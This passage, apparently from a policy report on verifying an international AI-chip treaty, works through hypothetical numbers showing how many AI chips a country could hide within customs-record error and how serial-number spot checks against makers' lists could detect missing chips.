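In a hypothetical example, a country's customs records show imports of 500,000 AI chips over three years, but the true number could be up to 5 percent higher. The country could therefore have up to 25,000 unrecorded chips. That many would fill 3,125 eight-chip servers, which would be worth about $1.25 billion and weigh about 400 tonnes, roughly the load of four large cargo planes. If each chip used as much power as an H100, the country could split them among three sites of about 8,300 chips each, all too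 small for satellites to detect reliably.

An accuracy of 5 percent is optimistic, judging by how far the published figures for Taiwan's exports to Malaysia disagree.

Honest errors would partly cancel out. Imports average about 13,900 chips a month, so a typical error of 5 percent is about 700 chips. If the errors are independent, the typical error over 36 months is √36 × 700, or about 4,200 chips. But a government hiding chips would understate its imports every month, so inspectors would have to allow for the full 25,000.

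The uncertainty grows when chips also leave the stockpile. Suppose the country reports exporting 100,000 of the 500,000 chips and scrapping 50,000, which should leave 350,000. If each figure is wrong by 5 percent in the country's favour, the hidden reserve is 25,000 + 5,000 + 2,500, or 32,500 chips, which is 9 percent of the declared stockpile.

Serial numbers would remove much of this uncertainty. If chip makers' lists show 525,000 chips going to the country and it declares only 500,000, comparing the lists identifies the 25,000 that are missing. If the country instead declares all 525,000 but moves 25,000 to a secret site, inspectors would need to ask to see chips chosen at random from the makers' lists. With about 5 percent missing, 62 checks would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one of the missing chips. If the country had hidden only 1,000, they would need about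 1,570 checks for the same chance.

Inspectors would have to choose which chips to check from the makers' lists, because checking only the chips the country showed them could never reveal a missing one. Even then, a missing chip would not prove cheating. If companies had lost track of 1 percent of their chips for innocent reasons, 62 checks would include at least one of those chips almost half the time.

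The makers' lists would have to cover every country, so that chips bought through a front company abroad would show up as missing in that country. They would also have to start before the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include about 1.1 million attributed to China as a whole and many that belong to smaller companies.

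For those older chips, inspectors might have no complete list of serial numbers to compare with a country's first declaration. Past export records from Taiwan and other suppliers would then be one of the few independent checks, and a government that joined the treaty later could not change them.
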